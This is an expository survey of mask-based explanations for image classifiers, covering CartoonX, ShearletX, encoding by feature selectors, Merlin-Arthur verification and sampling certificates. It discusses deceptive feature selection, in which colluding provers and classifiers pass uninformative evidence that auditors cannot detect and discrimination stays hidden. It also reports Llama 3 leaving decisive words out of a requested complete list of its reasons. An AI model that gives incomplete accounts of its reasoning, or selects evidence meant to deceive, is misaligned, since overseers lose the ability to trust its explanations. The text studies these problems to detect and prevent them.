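The noise has to adapt to the scale because coarse coefficients are usually much larger than fine ones. Noise of a single strength would either overwhelm the details or hardly disturb the coarse structure. Using zeros instead of noise made the pictures much less meaningful. The choice of distortion measure made no visible difference, and neither did the type of wavelet, except that the Haar wavelet produced pictures made of large squares.

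In the final picture, blurring an area adds little to the penalty because a single coarse coefficient covers a large area, while showing it in detail takes many coefficients. Sharp detail therefore suggests that the classifier's decision depends on it. In a photograph classified as "sports car", CartoonX blurred an SUV and some dogs, and in one classified as "basketball" it blurred the crowd. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* concludes that the blurred objects are irrelevant, but the pictures, like any sufficient mask, show only that the decision stays the same without those details.

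On 100 random ImageNet photographs, CartoonX reached lower distortion than the other methods when few coefficients were kept. The wavelet transform alone does not produce this advantage, since restoring wavelet coefficients in random order was no better than restoring pixels in random order. A harder baseline would be to keep the largest wavelet coefficients, as image compression does, without using the classifier. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* mentions the parallel with compression but does not list this baseline among its comparisons. Without it, we can't tell how much of the low distortion comes from finding the classifier's evidence and how much from compressing the photograph well.

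### From wavelets to shearlets

Wavelets describe long edges inefficiently because their patches are roughly square. A shearlet coefficient records the change in brightness across a long, thin patch, which can lie at many angles. All shearlets come from one function ψ by stretching, shearing and shifting:

$$\psi_{a,s,t}(x)=a^{-3/4}\,\psi\bigl(A_a^{-1}S_s^{-1}(x-t)\bigr),\qquad A_a=\begin{pmatrix}a&0\\0&\sqrt a\end{pmatrix},\quad S_s=\begin{pmatrix}1&s\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

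Here $a$ sets the scale, $s$ the direction and $t$ the position. At $a$ = 1/256, each shearlet covers a patch about 1/256 wide and 1/16 long, so about 16 shearlets cover an edge of length 1 that would take 256 square patches of that width. *On the sample complexity of Fourier compressed sensing* (2026) similarly reports that, for cartoon-like images in general, about $2^j$ wavelet coefficients but only about $2^{j/2}$ shearlet coefficients are non-negligible at scale $j$.

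Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, use this for a method called ShearletX. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the shearlet transform and $\Phi_c$ for the probability of the predicted class, it solves

$$\max_m\ \mathbb{E}_u\bigl[\Phi_c(\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal{S}x+(1-m)\odot u))\bigr]-\lambda_1\|m\|_1-\lambda_2\|\mathcal{S}^{-1}(m\odot\mathcal{S}x)\|_1.$$

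The first penalty keeps the mask sparse and replaces the smoothness requirement. The second penalizes the sum of the pixel values in the resulting picture, which removes blurred areas that the classifier does not need. In CartoonX, a blurred area may remain because it matters or because it adds little to the penalty. WaveletX, a variant that uses the two-penalty objective with wavelets, produces pictures with far fewer such areas than CartoonX. For this comparison, Kolek and colleagues ran CartoonX with WaveletX's settings, including 300 steps instead of 2,000, so it does not show CartoonX's results at its original settings.

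Like the bottleneck method of Schulz and colleagues, ShearletX maximises the class probability instead of preserving it, so it is not strictly a rate-distortion explanation. In CartoonX, however, rewarding a high probability made no visible difference to the pictures.

### Edges that the original does not contain

Kolek and colleagues define explanation artifacts as edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original. If the classifier responds to these edges, the explanation includes evidence absent from the original image. In their example, a pixel mask without smoothness constraints produced an artificial barn over a photograph of a barn.

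They prove that masking shearlet or wavelet coefficients cannot create such edges in an idealised image of unlimited resolution. At an edge, the coefficients shrink slowly as the scale $a$ goes to zero. At a point and direction without an edge, the shearlet coefficients shrink faster than any power of $a$. Multiplying them by mask entries between 0 and 1 can only make them smaller:

$$|m(a,s,t)\,\mathcal{S}x(a,s,t)|\le|\mathcal{S}x(a,s,t)|=O(a^N)\quad\text{for every } N.$$

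The masked image therefore has no edge there either.

Both proofs have gaps. The one for shearlets assumes that transforming the masked image again returns exactly the masked coefficients. This fails for a redundant transform, which has more coefficients than the image has pixels. For example, suppose a transform stores a number twice and its inverse averages the two copies. The number 6 becomes 6 and 6. Masking one copy leaves 6 and 0, which average to 3, and transforming 3 gives 3 and 3 instead of 6 and 0. The conclusion may still hold, because shearlets far apart in position or direction overlap little, but the proof would have to show this.

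The theorem for wavelets is stated for every orthonormal basis of wavelets with limited extent, but it holds only if the wavelets are smooth enough. It is false for the Haar wavelet, for example. If an image brightens evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, keeping only the average and the coarsest Haar coefficient gives a left half of 1/4 and a right half of 3/4, with a new edge between them.

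For real images, Kolek and colleagues measure artifacts with a hallucination score, the number of edge pixels that appear only in the explanation divided by the number of edge pixels in the original. If the original has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 40, the score is 0.02. A score of about 0.01 corresponds to very few visible artifacts. But dividing by the original's edge pixels favours sparse explanations. For the same original, an explanation with only 20 edge pixels would score 0.01 even if all of them were artificial.

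### Conciseness, preciseness and the tests

The second measure, the conciseness-preciseness score, compares how much of the decision survives with how much of the image remains:

$$\text{CP}=\frac{\text{retained class probability}}{\text{retained image information}}.$$

Both quantities are ratios of the value after masking to the value before. Kolek and colleagues measure information as the sum of the absolute coefficients, the same sum over pixels, or the exponential of the entropy of the coefficients' shares of the total energy. The last acts as an effective number of coefficients, since $n$ equal coefficients give $n$. It differs from the mutual information of the bottleneck methods, and it can increase even when the mask removes most of the energy. For example, four coefficients with energy shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 1.18. If the mask drops the largest, the other three give 3,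 so the retained information rises to about 250%.

A ratio can also favor a mask that loses the classifier's decision. A mask that retains 90% of the probability and 5% of the information scores 18, while one that retains 40% and 2% scores 20, even if the network no longer predicts the class from it. A rate-distortion explanation with a fixed limit on distortion would reject the second mask.

The main test used 500 random ImageNet photographs and the ResNet18 classifier. The baselines were WaveletX, pixel masks without smoothness constraints, and the extremal-perturbation method's smooth masks, which kept 20% of the image area.

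| Method | Artificial edges | Conciseness-preciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask without constraints | extremely many | highest on the entropy version |
| Smooth pixel mask | almost none | below ShearletX on all three versions |
| WaveletX | few | below ShearletX on all three versions |
| ShearletX | few, slightly fewer than WaveletX | high on all three versions |

The results were similar for a second classifier, MobileNetV3-Small, and for smooth masks that kept 5% or 10% of the area. This makes it unlikely that ShearletX did better only because the smooth masks were too large. The test still favours ShearletX somewhat, because ShearletX's second penalty directly reduces the pixel sum that one version of the score uses.

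Kolek and colleagues also restored coefficients in order of relevance for 50 photographs and three classifiers. With ShearletX, the class probability rose fastest at first, then collapsed after the selected coefficients ran out and the rest followed in arbitrary order. ShearletX is also slow, taking 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for smooth pixel masks, 8 for WaveletX and 0.13 for Grad-CAM, which needs a single backward pass.

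### Few coefficients, many pixels

With five scales of Haar wavelets, a 256 by 256 pixel image has 64 coefficients for average brightness, each covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A mask that keeps only these 64 coefficients has a rate of 0.1% but still shows a coarse version of the whole image, so its rate can't be meaningfully compared with that of a mask that keeps 64 pixels.

Percentages are even harder to compare for shearlets. The software used for ShearletX computes 49 coefficients per pixel and colour, so a mask has about 3.2 million entries instead of 65,536. Keeping 1% of them leaves about 32,000, half as many as the image has pixels. An edge needs fewer shearlets than wavelets, but they are selected from a much larger set, so each kept entry takes about 22 bits to identify, compared with 16 for a pixel.

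The reader sees only the picture rebuilt from these coefficients, which can omit part of the mask. If a sky has no texture, its fine coefficients are close to zero. The mask may need to keep them so that noise does not fill the sky, but the picture looks the same whether they are multiplied by 1 or by 0. The absence of texture may therefore be part of the explanation even though the picture does not show this. Similarly, Kolek and colleagues warn that a region that is black in a CartoonX picture may still be relevant if it was already black in the photograph.

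### Later methods

Recent work has extended the idea to other kinds of data, often without the computationally heavy search. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) compute the gradient of the class score with respect to each wavelet coefficient of an image, a sound or a three-dimensional scan. This gives relevance scores instead of a sufficient set. Adding up the scores at each scale showed that networks trained to resist adversarial manipulation relied more on coarse scales than an ordinary network did.

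On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the method's best variant scored 0.447 when the most relevant features were inserted first, compared with 0.364 for the best pixel-based method. When they were deleted first, where lower is better, it scored 0.049 compared with 0.113. On sounds, however, its deletion score was 0.260, much worse than the 0.047 of integrated gradients. The main comparison covers only gradient-based methods, so it does not rank this approach against CartoonX or ShearletX.

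For time series, *CENDRe* (2026) places a transform and its inverse in front of a trained network. The two cancel out, so the predictions stay the same, but one can compute a mask over frequencies. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) learns masks that show which frequencies matter and when, and accepts any linear transform with a stable inverse. *RW-Net* (2025) applies the CartoonX objective to classifying three-dimensional point clouds from few examples.

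### Pictures of mistakes

CartoonX and ShearletX give striking results on misclassified photographs. MobileNetV3-Small classified a man holding a dog as "diaper", and in the CartoonX picture he seems to be holding a baby. It classified a dog on a leopard-patterned chair as "Egyptian cat", and in the picture the dog's head joins parts of the chair that look like a cat's body. In a third case, the stripes of a sweater resembled a screw. ShearletX pictures showed what looked like a crab in a photograph of clothes hangers and an iron in one of a football.

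These pictures suggest hypotheses about the mistakes, but a person has to recognise the cat or the crab in them, which is easier for someone who knows the predicted class. CartoonX also produced pictures that nobody could interpret, mostly for photographs that other methods did not explain well either.

An explanation with a low hallucination score can still be misleading, because the score counts only new edges. The outline of the crab can consist entirely of edges from the hangers. The search can create a shape that nobody would see in the full photograph by choosing which edges to keep, and that choice then conveys the class. One could test the explanation of the "Egyptian cat" by replacing the leopard pattern in the original photograph with plain fabric. If the network still predicted a cat, the pattern would not have been necessary for the mistake.

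## When the choice of features gives away the class

A mask passes on information through both the values of the features it keeps and the choice of those features. Encoding is the failure in which the choice, not the values, reveals the class.

Suppose every image in a data set has a black pixel at its left edge and another at its right edge, and half of the images belong to class 1 and half to class 0. A selector keeps only the left pixel if the image belongs to class 1 and only the right pixel if it belongs to class 0. A second model, the predictor, learns to predict the class from the masked images. It reaches full accuracy by checking which side the visible pixel is on. The pixel's value provides 0 bits of information about the class, because both pixels are black in every image. The full 1 bit comes from the selector's choice of pixel, which the two models in effect use as a code for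 the class.

### Joint training and fixed classifiers

A selector can learn to encode the class in its choice of features without anyone designing it to. L2X and VIBI train the selector and the predictor together and reward correct predictions, so any code that helps the predictor raises the reward. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor still classified 96.0% of the images correctly.

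They also prove that optimizing the objective leads the selector to encode the class in its choice of features. If the input determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and every kept feature adds to a penalty, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. When the input leaves the class uncertain, the selector can encode that uncertainty too, because the predictor can link each mask to its own list of class probabilities. Even keeping only four of 49 patches, as in one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, allows 211,876 different masks.

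A rate-distortion explanation uses the original classifier, which was not trained on masked images and so could not have learned a code. If the mask keeps one black pixel and random values replace the rest, the classifier receives an image that is almost all noise, and the distortion is about as high as for the empty mask. Chen and colleagues also used the original classifier for their own L2X accuracy figures, replacing the missing features with zeros. Using the original classifier rules out a private code, although Jethani and colleagues, like Heiß and colleagues, object to such unnatural inputs.

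A fixed classifier can still respond to the shape of the mask. In their paper on Merlin-Arthur classifiers, Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with an entirely black image. A mask keeps a cat-shaped region, uniform noise fills the rest, and the classifier detects a cat. For a photograph classified as "cat", a search could select a region of the same shape from a dark sofa, and we would then learn nothing about the animal from the low distortion. Conditional replacement would usually prevent this, because black pixels tend to have black neighbours, so a realistic filling would hide the outline. The artificial edges discussed in the previous section are a milder form of the same problem.

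### An evaluator trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to train the predictor on masks that have nothing to do with the class. For each training input, a coin flip decides for every feature whether to keep it, and the predictor $q$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\log q(y\,|\,x_r)\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the random mask. Since the mask carries no information about the class, the best possible predictor reports the true probability of each class given the values of the kept features. For the black left pixel it would report 1/2. Jethani and colleagues use this predictor in two ways. As EVAL-X, it scores masks from any method. In REAL-X, it replaces the jointly trained predictor, and the selector has to find small masks from which it can predict the class.

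The experiment compared REAL-X with L2X, a similar method called INVASE, and BASE-X, a version of REAL-X that trains both models jointly. A model that saw the whole digit reached 97.8% accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about what guessing achieves. Two details of the set-up make the contrast starker. For each method, Jethani and colleagues chose the setting with the fewest features whose accuracy stayed within five percentage points of the full model's, which favours the setting that best encodes the class in its choice of features. Also, a random mask over 784 pixels keeps about 392 of them, so EVAL-X's training included practically no masks with a single pixel. Its result for L2X is therefore an extrapolation,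 but there is little reason to doubt it, since one background pixel cannot identify a digit.

REAL-X also has an advantage under EVAL-X because its training objective matches that test. In a check that did not depend on EVAL-X, two radiologists ranked the masks for 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. On these X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X. The two classes were nearly equal in size, so guessing would score about 50%.

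### When the mask omits a switch

Encoding can occur even when every kept feature is relevant. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality in patients with chest pain. An abnormal value of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, makes cardiac imaging informative, while a normal value means that a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can keep whichever image matters and leave out troponin, because the choice of image encodes whether troponin was abnormal. A reader of the explanation then can't see that troponin influenced the prediction.

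In simulated data with such a switch, REAL-X selected the switch for every input, while the jointly trained methods selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs, depending on the method and data set. But REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE and BASE-X. These made up as much as 10.7% of its selections, compared with at most 3.1% for the other two methods.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned these observations into a definition. Let $v$ be a set of features, $a$ their values, and $E_v$ a variable that is 1 if the selector chooses $v$ and 0 otherwise. An explanation method encodes if, with positive probability, it produces a set and values for which the class $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

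$$P(y\,|\,x_v=a,\ E_v=1)\neq P(y\,|\,x_v=a).$$

In the example with the two black pixels, the left side for class 1 is 1 and the right side is 1/2. A method that keeps the same features for every input never encodes, because its choice cannot vary with the class. The class $y$ may be the true class or a model's output, so the definition also applies to explanations of a classifier.

By this definition, rate-distortion explanations can also encode, even with a fixed classifier. One example is a classifier that outputs $x_1$ if $x_3=1$ and $x_2$ if $x_3=0$, with fair coin flips replacing the features that are not kept. At (1, 0, 1), keeping $x_1$ preserves the output with probability 3/4, keeping $x_3$ with probability 1/2 and keeping $x_2$ with probability 1/4. At (1, 0, 0), the best single feature is $x_2$. The best masks of size one always omit the switch $x_3$, and the value they keep equals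 the output for all eight inputs. A reader who knows how the search works can therefore infer the output with certainty, even though the mask preserves it with probability only 3/4.

That survival probability is still correct, because the fixed classifier receives only the kept values and random replacements, not the reason for the choice. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that $x_3$ played no part. Requiring a higher δ helps. At δ = 1, the kept values determine the output, so knowing which features were chosen adds no information about it.

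### Which scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish two levels of detection. A score weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation achieves the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every encoding explanation scores lower than every non-encoding one.

ROAR, a test that removes the selected features and retrains a model on the rest, fails at both levels. It gives an explanation the best score when the remaining features carry no information about the class. In the example with the switch, removing $x_1$ whenever $x_3=1$, and $x_2$ otherwise, leaves nothing useful for predicting the class, so the explanation gets the top score despite omitting the switch. FRESH, a related test, fails for the same reason. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) raises the separate objection that attributions with less information about the model can get better ROAR scores,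 and that blurring them without regard to the model often improves their scores.

EVAL-X detects encoding weakly but not strongly. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gives the correct class, so 0 is perfect and guessing between two equally likely classes gives −0.69. In the example, keeping whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ the switch selects scores ln 0.75, or −0.29. Always keeping $x_1$ does not encode, but scores only −0.56. Keeping the switch along with the feature it selects would score 0, so the encoding explanation scores best only when the mask is too small to include everything relevant. This case matters in practice because people usually want small masks.

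Puli and colleagues' own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y\,|\,x_v=a)\bigr].$$

The penalty is the mutual information between the class and the choice of features, given the values of the chosen features. It is zero exactly when the method does not encode. With the paper's α = 20, the encoding explanation's score in the example drops from −0.29 to about −4.6, while the score for always keeping $x_1$ stays at −0.56.

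Puli and colleagues tested the scores on photographs by combining four patches into one image. The colour of one patch determines which of two animal pictures gives the image its class.

| Explanation | Encodes | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal it points to | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the same animal patch | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position of the patch signals the class | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
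| Patch that looks most like the predicted class | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that the colour points to, without the colour | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X ranks all three encoding explanations below both of the others. The proof of strong detection is weaker than the table suggests, because it shows that some α is large enough for any one pair of explanations, not that a single α works for all pairs. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that a small α lets some encoding explanations score well, and that a large α lowers the scores of non-encoding explanations if the estimate of the penalty is off.

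They then limited REAL-X to a single patch. For every image in the data set, it kept the animal that the colour indicates and omitted the colour, so its selection also encoded the class, although REAL-X was designed to prevent this. Its predictor cannot infer the class from which patch was selected, but the animal was still the best single patch to keep.

Explanations written by the language model Llama 3 had the same omission. Puli and colleagues gave it short reviews that each used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, then ended with either "that is it" or a request to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment and for all the words on which it based its selection. For more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78. The test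 covered only one model and one artificial template, but it shows that a model asked for a complete list may still leave out words that matter.

### Adding an adversary

All of these scores depend on a model of how likely each class is given a subset of features, and that model may be wrong. Wäldchen and colleagues avoid needing such a model by using an adversary to search for codes. Their classifier, Arthur, sees only selected features. One selector, Merlin, chooses features to make Arthur output the correct class, and another, Morgana, chooses features to make it output the wrong one. Arthur's input does not include which selector chose the features, and it can answer "Don't know". The names come from interactive proof systems, in which a verifier checks evidence from an untrusted prover.

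Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Without Morgana, Merlin can send the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur learns to tell the class from which one he receives. Morgana can fool him by sending the sky from a picture of a boat. To avoid this, Arthur has to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin can no longer use them to convey the class. Merlin does better to send the boat itself, because Morgana cannot find one in a picture without a boat.

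This arrangement trains a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. Its guarantee also concerns how informative the features are about the true class, though that class can be a record of past decisions, such as whom a company hired.

Completeness is at least $1-\epsilon_c$ if, in each class, Arthur answers correctly on Merlin's features with at least that probability. Soundness is at least $1-\epsilon_s$ if, in each class, Morgana gets him to give the wrong answer with probability at most $\epsilon_s$. Anyone can estimate both error rates on test data.

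The quantity of interest is harder to measure. The average precision of Merlin's features is

$$\mathrm{Pr}(M)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[P_x\bigl(c(x)=c(y)\,\big|\,x\text{ contains }M(y)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $c$ gives the true class and $M(y)$ is what Merlin sends for the input $y$. It is the probability that another input with the same feature belongs to the same class. Sea and sky have a precision of 1/2. Estimating it directly would take many inputs that share exactly the same feature, and a patch of a photograph large enough to be informative rarely occurs twice.

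### What the bound says

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this precision. With the abbreviation $\rho=\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha$, it reads

$$\mathrm{Pr}(M)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\rho}{1-\epsilon_c+\rho/B}.$$

Here $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two constants, κ and α, express the assumptions. This α is unrelated to the α in STRIPE-X.

The proof uses the set of all features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of one class. Completeness means that nearly every input of that class contains at least one of these features. Soundness means that few inputs of the other class do, since Morgana could otherwise use the features to fool Arthur. The features therefore indicate the class as a group, but not necessarily individually. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how large this difference can be.

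Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with fourteen pictures. Class A has six pictures with one fish each and one picture with six fruits. Class B has six pictures with one fruit each and one picture with all six fish. Each fish occurs once in each class, so its precision is 1/2 and it carries no information about the class. But if Merlin sends a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, Arthur is right on twelve of the fourteen pictures, and Morgana can fool him only on the other two. This works because the fish are spread over six pictures in class A but all appear in one picture in class B.

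For a set of features $F$ and a feature $z$ in it, κ compares how crowded the features are in the two classes:

$$\kappa_l(z,F)=\frac{P_{-l}\bigl(x\text{ contains }z\mid x\text{ contains some feature of }F\bigr)}{P_{l}\bigl(x\text{ contains }z\mid x\text{ contains some feature of }F\bigr)}.$$

The subscript $l$ is the class that Merlin wants to indicate, and $-l$ is the other class. For the fish, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. Computing the constant κ for a data set means taking the worst feature of $F$ in each input, averaging over the inputs of class $l$ that contain any feature of $F$, and then taking the worst $F$ and the worse class. With κ = 6 and both error rates at 1/7, the bound guarantees a precision of only 0.36, which is consistent with the true value of 1/2.

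The other constant, α, is Morgana's success rate relative to Merlin's, measured only on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses. A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sound when he is not. Wäldchen and colleagues construct an example in which images of one class have only a few non-zero pixels, which add up to a fixed number, and images of the other class contain the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin easily finds these pixels in the sparse images, but to find them in the other class, Morgana would have to solve a problem that is hard in general. An α of 1/2 weakens the bound as much as doubling κ.

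With both error rates at 5%, equally large classes and α = 1, the bound gives the following guarantees.

| κ | Average precision at least | Information about the class at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.31 bits |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.03 bits |
| 100 | 0.11 | no guarantee |

The theorem assumes two classes and exactly one correct class per input. It uses error rates on the true distribution. With 10,000 test inputs, sampling adds at most about 1.5 percentage points to each error rate at 95% confidence. Any difference between the test data and the real world adds more. If boats in the test data are always on water, the water is informative there, and the selected features will reflect that.

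A separate theorem does not need κ and α but assumes a perfect Morgana. If Arthur fails on a share ε of inputs, then Merlin's features determine the class on the rest. In the example, these remaining inputs are the twelve pictures with a single fish or fruit. A perfect Morgana is feasible for small tables because there are few sets to check. For example, 14 columns give only 3,432 sets of seven columns.

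### Experiments with Merlin and Morgana

In one experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to hide discrimination. They removed marital status and relationship from census records, because these nearly reveal a person's sex, and trained Arthur to accept only men. They let Merlin send one feature, with a penalty for sending "sex".

When soundness did not count, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur inferred the person's sex from which feature he received. With a required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin sent "sex" despite the penalty. A larger penalty made him stop, but Arthur's accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination ended too. Once the two removed columns were restored, Merlin reached 71% under the large penalty, mostly by sending "relationship". This agrees with the theorem, because relationship is informative about sex. People must still decide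 whether using it amounts to discrimination, since the method does not determine this.

For comparison, ordinary networks were trained on the same task with an extra penalty for attributing the decision to sex. They still reached about 98% accuracy, compared with 75% without the sex feature, but none of six common explanation methods, including integrated gradients, highlighted that feature strongly.

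A second experiment used handwritten digits, where small features recur often enough to measure their precision. For both pairs tested, 2 versus 4 and 6 versus 9, the measured precision was always above the bound. The bound was close to the measured precision for large masks but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana was an optimiser that could work directly on each test image.

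With five digits and no Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even for small masks while the features became uninformative, which means the choice of features encoded the class. With Morgana, the encoding disappeared and the error rose as the masks shrank. Wäldchen and colleagues compare the version without Morgana to rate-distortion explanations, because an optimiser chooses the mask in both. But they trained Arthur on masked images, while a rate-distortion explanation leaves the classifier unchanged, so this experiment does not show that rate-distortion masks encode the class to the same extent.

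### Can anyone check the assumptions?

Wäldchen and colleagues write that they cannot currently confirm whether a data set has a small κ. They count the digit results as evidence that κ is small, since a large κ could have pushed the precision below a bound that assumes κ and 1/α stay moderate. This evidence covers only small images and a few pairs of digits. Also, a large κ allows Merlin to use uninformative features but does not force Merlin to use them.

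They do prove that κ is at most the number of features in a single input, which here is the number of different selections Merlin could send. If Merlin may send one fixed-size window from a 28-by-28-pixel image, the limit is at most 784. Guaranteeing a precision of 0.90 with 5% incompleteness would then require Morgana to succeed on fewer than one image in 15,000, and the digit collection has fewer test images than that. If Merlin may send any set of pixels, the limit is $2^{784}$, which is too large to be useful.

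Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, argues that a large κ may be harmless because it is hard to exploit. He supposes that Merlin and Arthur collude, and asks how uninformative their features can be while completeness and soundness stay acceptable. The proof starts from a known hard problem, choosing $k$ points of a network so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes an input outside the class. Each link becomes two inputs inside the class, which share an honest feature and a deceptive one. The honest feature occurs nowhere else, while the deceptive one also occurs in the two outside inputs for the link's endpoints, so its precision is 1/2. Merlin wants to use as many deceptive features as he can, but soundness suffers if together they occur in more than $k$ outside inputs, so finding the best deception means solving the original problem.

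The deception problem is thus hard unless P = NP. Under a further conjecture about dense networks, no efficient algorithm can always find a deception within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$ of the best one, where $m$ is the number of possible features. That factor is only about 10 for a hundred million features, and the result covers only the worst case. Gradient methods find useful masks even though finding the smallest mask is also hard in the worst case, so they might find useful deceptions too. Wäldchen warns that the result does not rule out deceptive selection.

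*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the Merlin-Arthur game from raw inputs to encodings made of concepts. It still states its guarantees for two classes and in terms of κ and Morgana's relative strength, and it acknowledges that an exhaustive search for the best Morgana is infeasible for high-dimensional data. But concepts could make κ easier to bound. If 50 concepts describe an input, κ is at most 50 when Merlin may send one concept, though the bound rises above two million when he may send any five.

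The relative success rate poses a more practical problem for outside audits. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that auditors could test a company's Arthur with their own Morgana. For the test to be reliable, this Morgana has to be about as powerful as the company's Merlin, but the company may have far more computing power to train Merlin.

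## What can be certified about a mask once it is found

Anyone who can run the classifier can test the central claim about a mask, that the decision usually stays the same when random values replace the features outside it. The test works even if the search returned a mask that is far from the smallest or whose shape reveals the class. Unlike the Merlin-Arthur bound, it doesn't require a retrained classifier.

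### Counting survivals in fresh samples

The test rounds the mask to zeros and ones, draws $n$ new obfuscations of the input and runs the classifier on each. Let $\hat p$ be the share that receives the original class and $p$ the true survival probability. For independent draws, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P(\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a margin of ε = 0.05 and a 5% risk of error, $n$ must be at least $\ln 20/(2\cdot0.05^2)$, or 600 draws. If the decision survives in 570 of them, the observed share is 0.95, and the true probability is at least 0.90 with 95% confidence. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality for a related certificate, but it limits errors in both directions and so needs 738 draws. A one-sided bound is enough for someone who relies on a mask, because they only need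 protection against an estimate that is too high.

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 draws for a margin of 0.01, because the number of draws grows with the inverse square of the margin. When nearly every draw survives, this is more than necessary. If a mask's true survival probability is below 0.95, the chance of 59 survivals in a row is less than 5%, so 59 survivals in a row are enough to certify 0.95 with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning, 600 survivals in a row certify 0.995, while Hoeffding's inequality gives only 0.95.

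The method also works for distortion if the score lies between 0 and 1, because half the squared change then lies between 0 and 1/2. With 600 draws, the margin is 0.025. Hoeffding's inequality gives no margin for the scores before the softmax, which are unbounded, because a single rare draw could dominate the average.

The certificate holds only for the reference distribution the samples were drawn from, and it is informative only when compared with the survival probability of the empty mask.

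### Samples the search has already used

Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the mask was fixed before the draws. A search instead selects a mask for doing well on its draws, and some masks do well by luck. Suppose 1,000 candidate masks each preserve the decision with probability 0.8, and a search tests each on 20 draws. Each mask has a 1.2% chance of preserving the decision on all 20, so about 12 of them will. The search returns one of these, which appears to preserve the decision 100% of the time but does so on only 80% of fresh draws. Gradient descent doesn't compare a list of candidates, but it also fits the mask to the draws used in the search.

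Drawing 600 new samples is much easier than reusing the search's samples and requiring the margin to hold for all possible masks at once. An image with 784 pixels has $2^{784}$ masks, so this requirement raises the number of draws from 600 to about 109,000. For a photograph with 150,528 features, the number is about 21 million.

Using fresh samples to choose among masks weakens the guarantee in the same way. A researcher who tests ten masks and publishes the best one needs 1,060 draws per mask for the same guarantee. Assumed density filtering draws no samples, so it cannot reuse them, but its estimate of the distortion has no known error bound. Its masks therefore also need to be tested on fresh samples.

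### Sufficient, but neither necessary nor unique

Even a perfect certificate doesn't establish whether the classifier needed the features in the mask. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a classifier that checks whether a string contains three consecutive zeros. In the string 01000010, positions 3 to 5 and positions 4 to 6 are each sufficient on their own. Changing position 3 to 1 leaves the second triple intact, so position 3 isn't necessary, though a reader who saw only the first triple might conclude that it was.

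To find out which features are necessary, we have to ask what would change the decision. Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, call a set of features a contrastive example if changing only those features can change the class. In the string, position 4 alone is a contrastive example, and so is position 5 alone. Positions 3 and 6 form one only together.

Bassan and Katz prove that a set of features that guarantees the output must contain at least one feature from every contrastive example. If the set contained no features from one of these examples, changing that example's features could change the class while the whole set stayed fixed. Positions 4 and 5 therefore belong to every sufficient set, while positions 3 and 6 can replace each other, a difference that a single mask cannot show.

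The result holds only for sets that guarantee the output for all completions. Fixing only positions 4 and 5 preserves the decision with probability 3/4 under fair coin flips, because the decision changes only if positions 3 and 6 both come up 1. For the three-feature classifier at (1, 1, 1), changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, yet the mask {1} omits $x_2$ and still preserves the decision with probability 3/4. A mask that is allowed some error can therefore omit a feature that could reverse the decision by itself.

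### Survival on average and in the worst case

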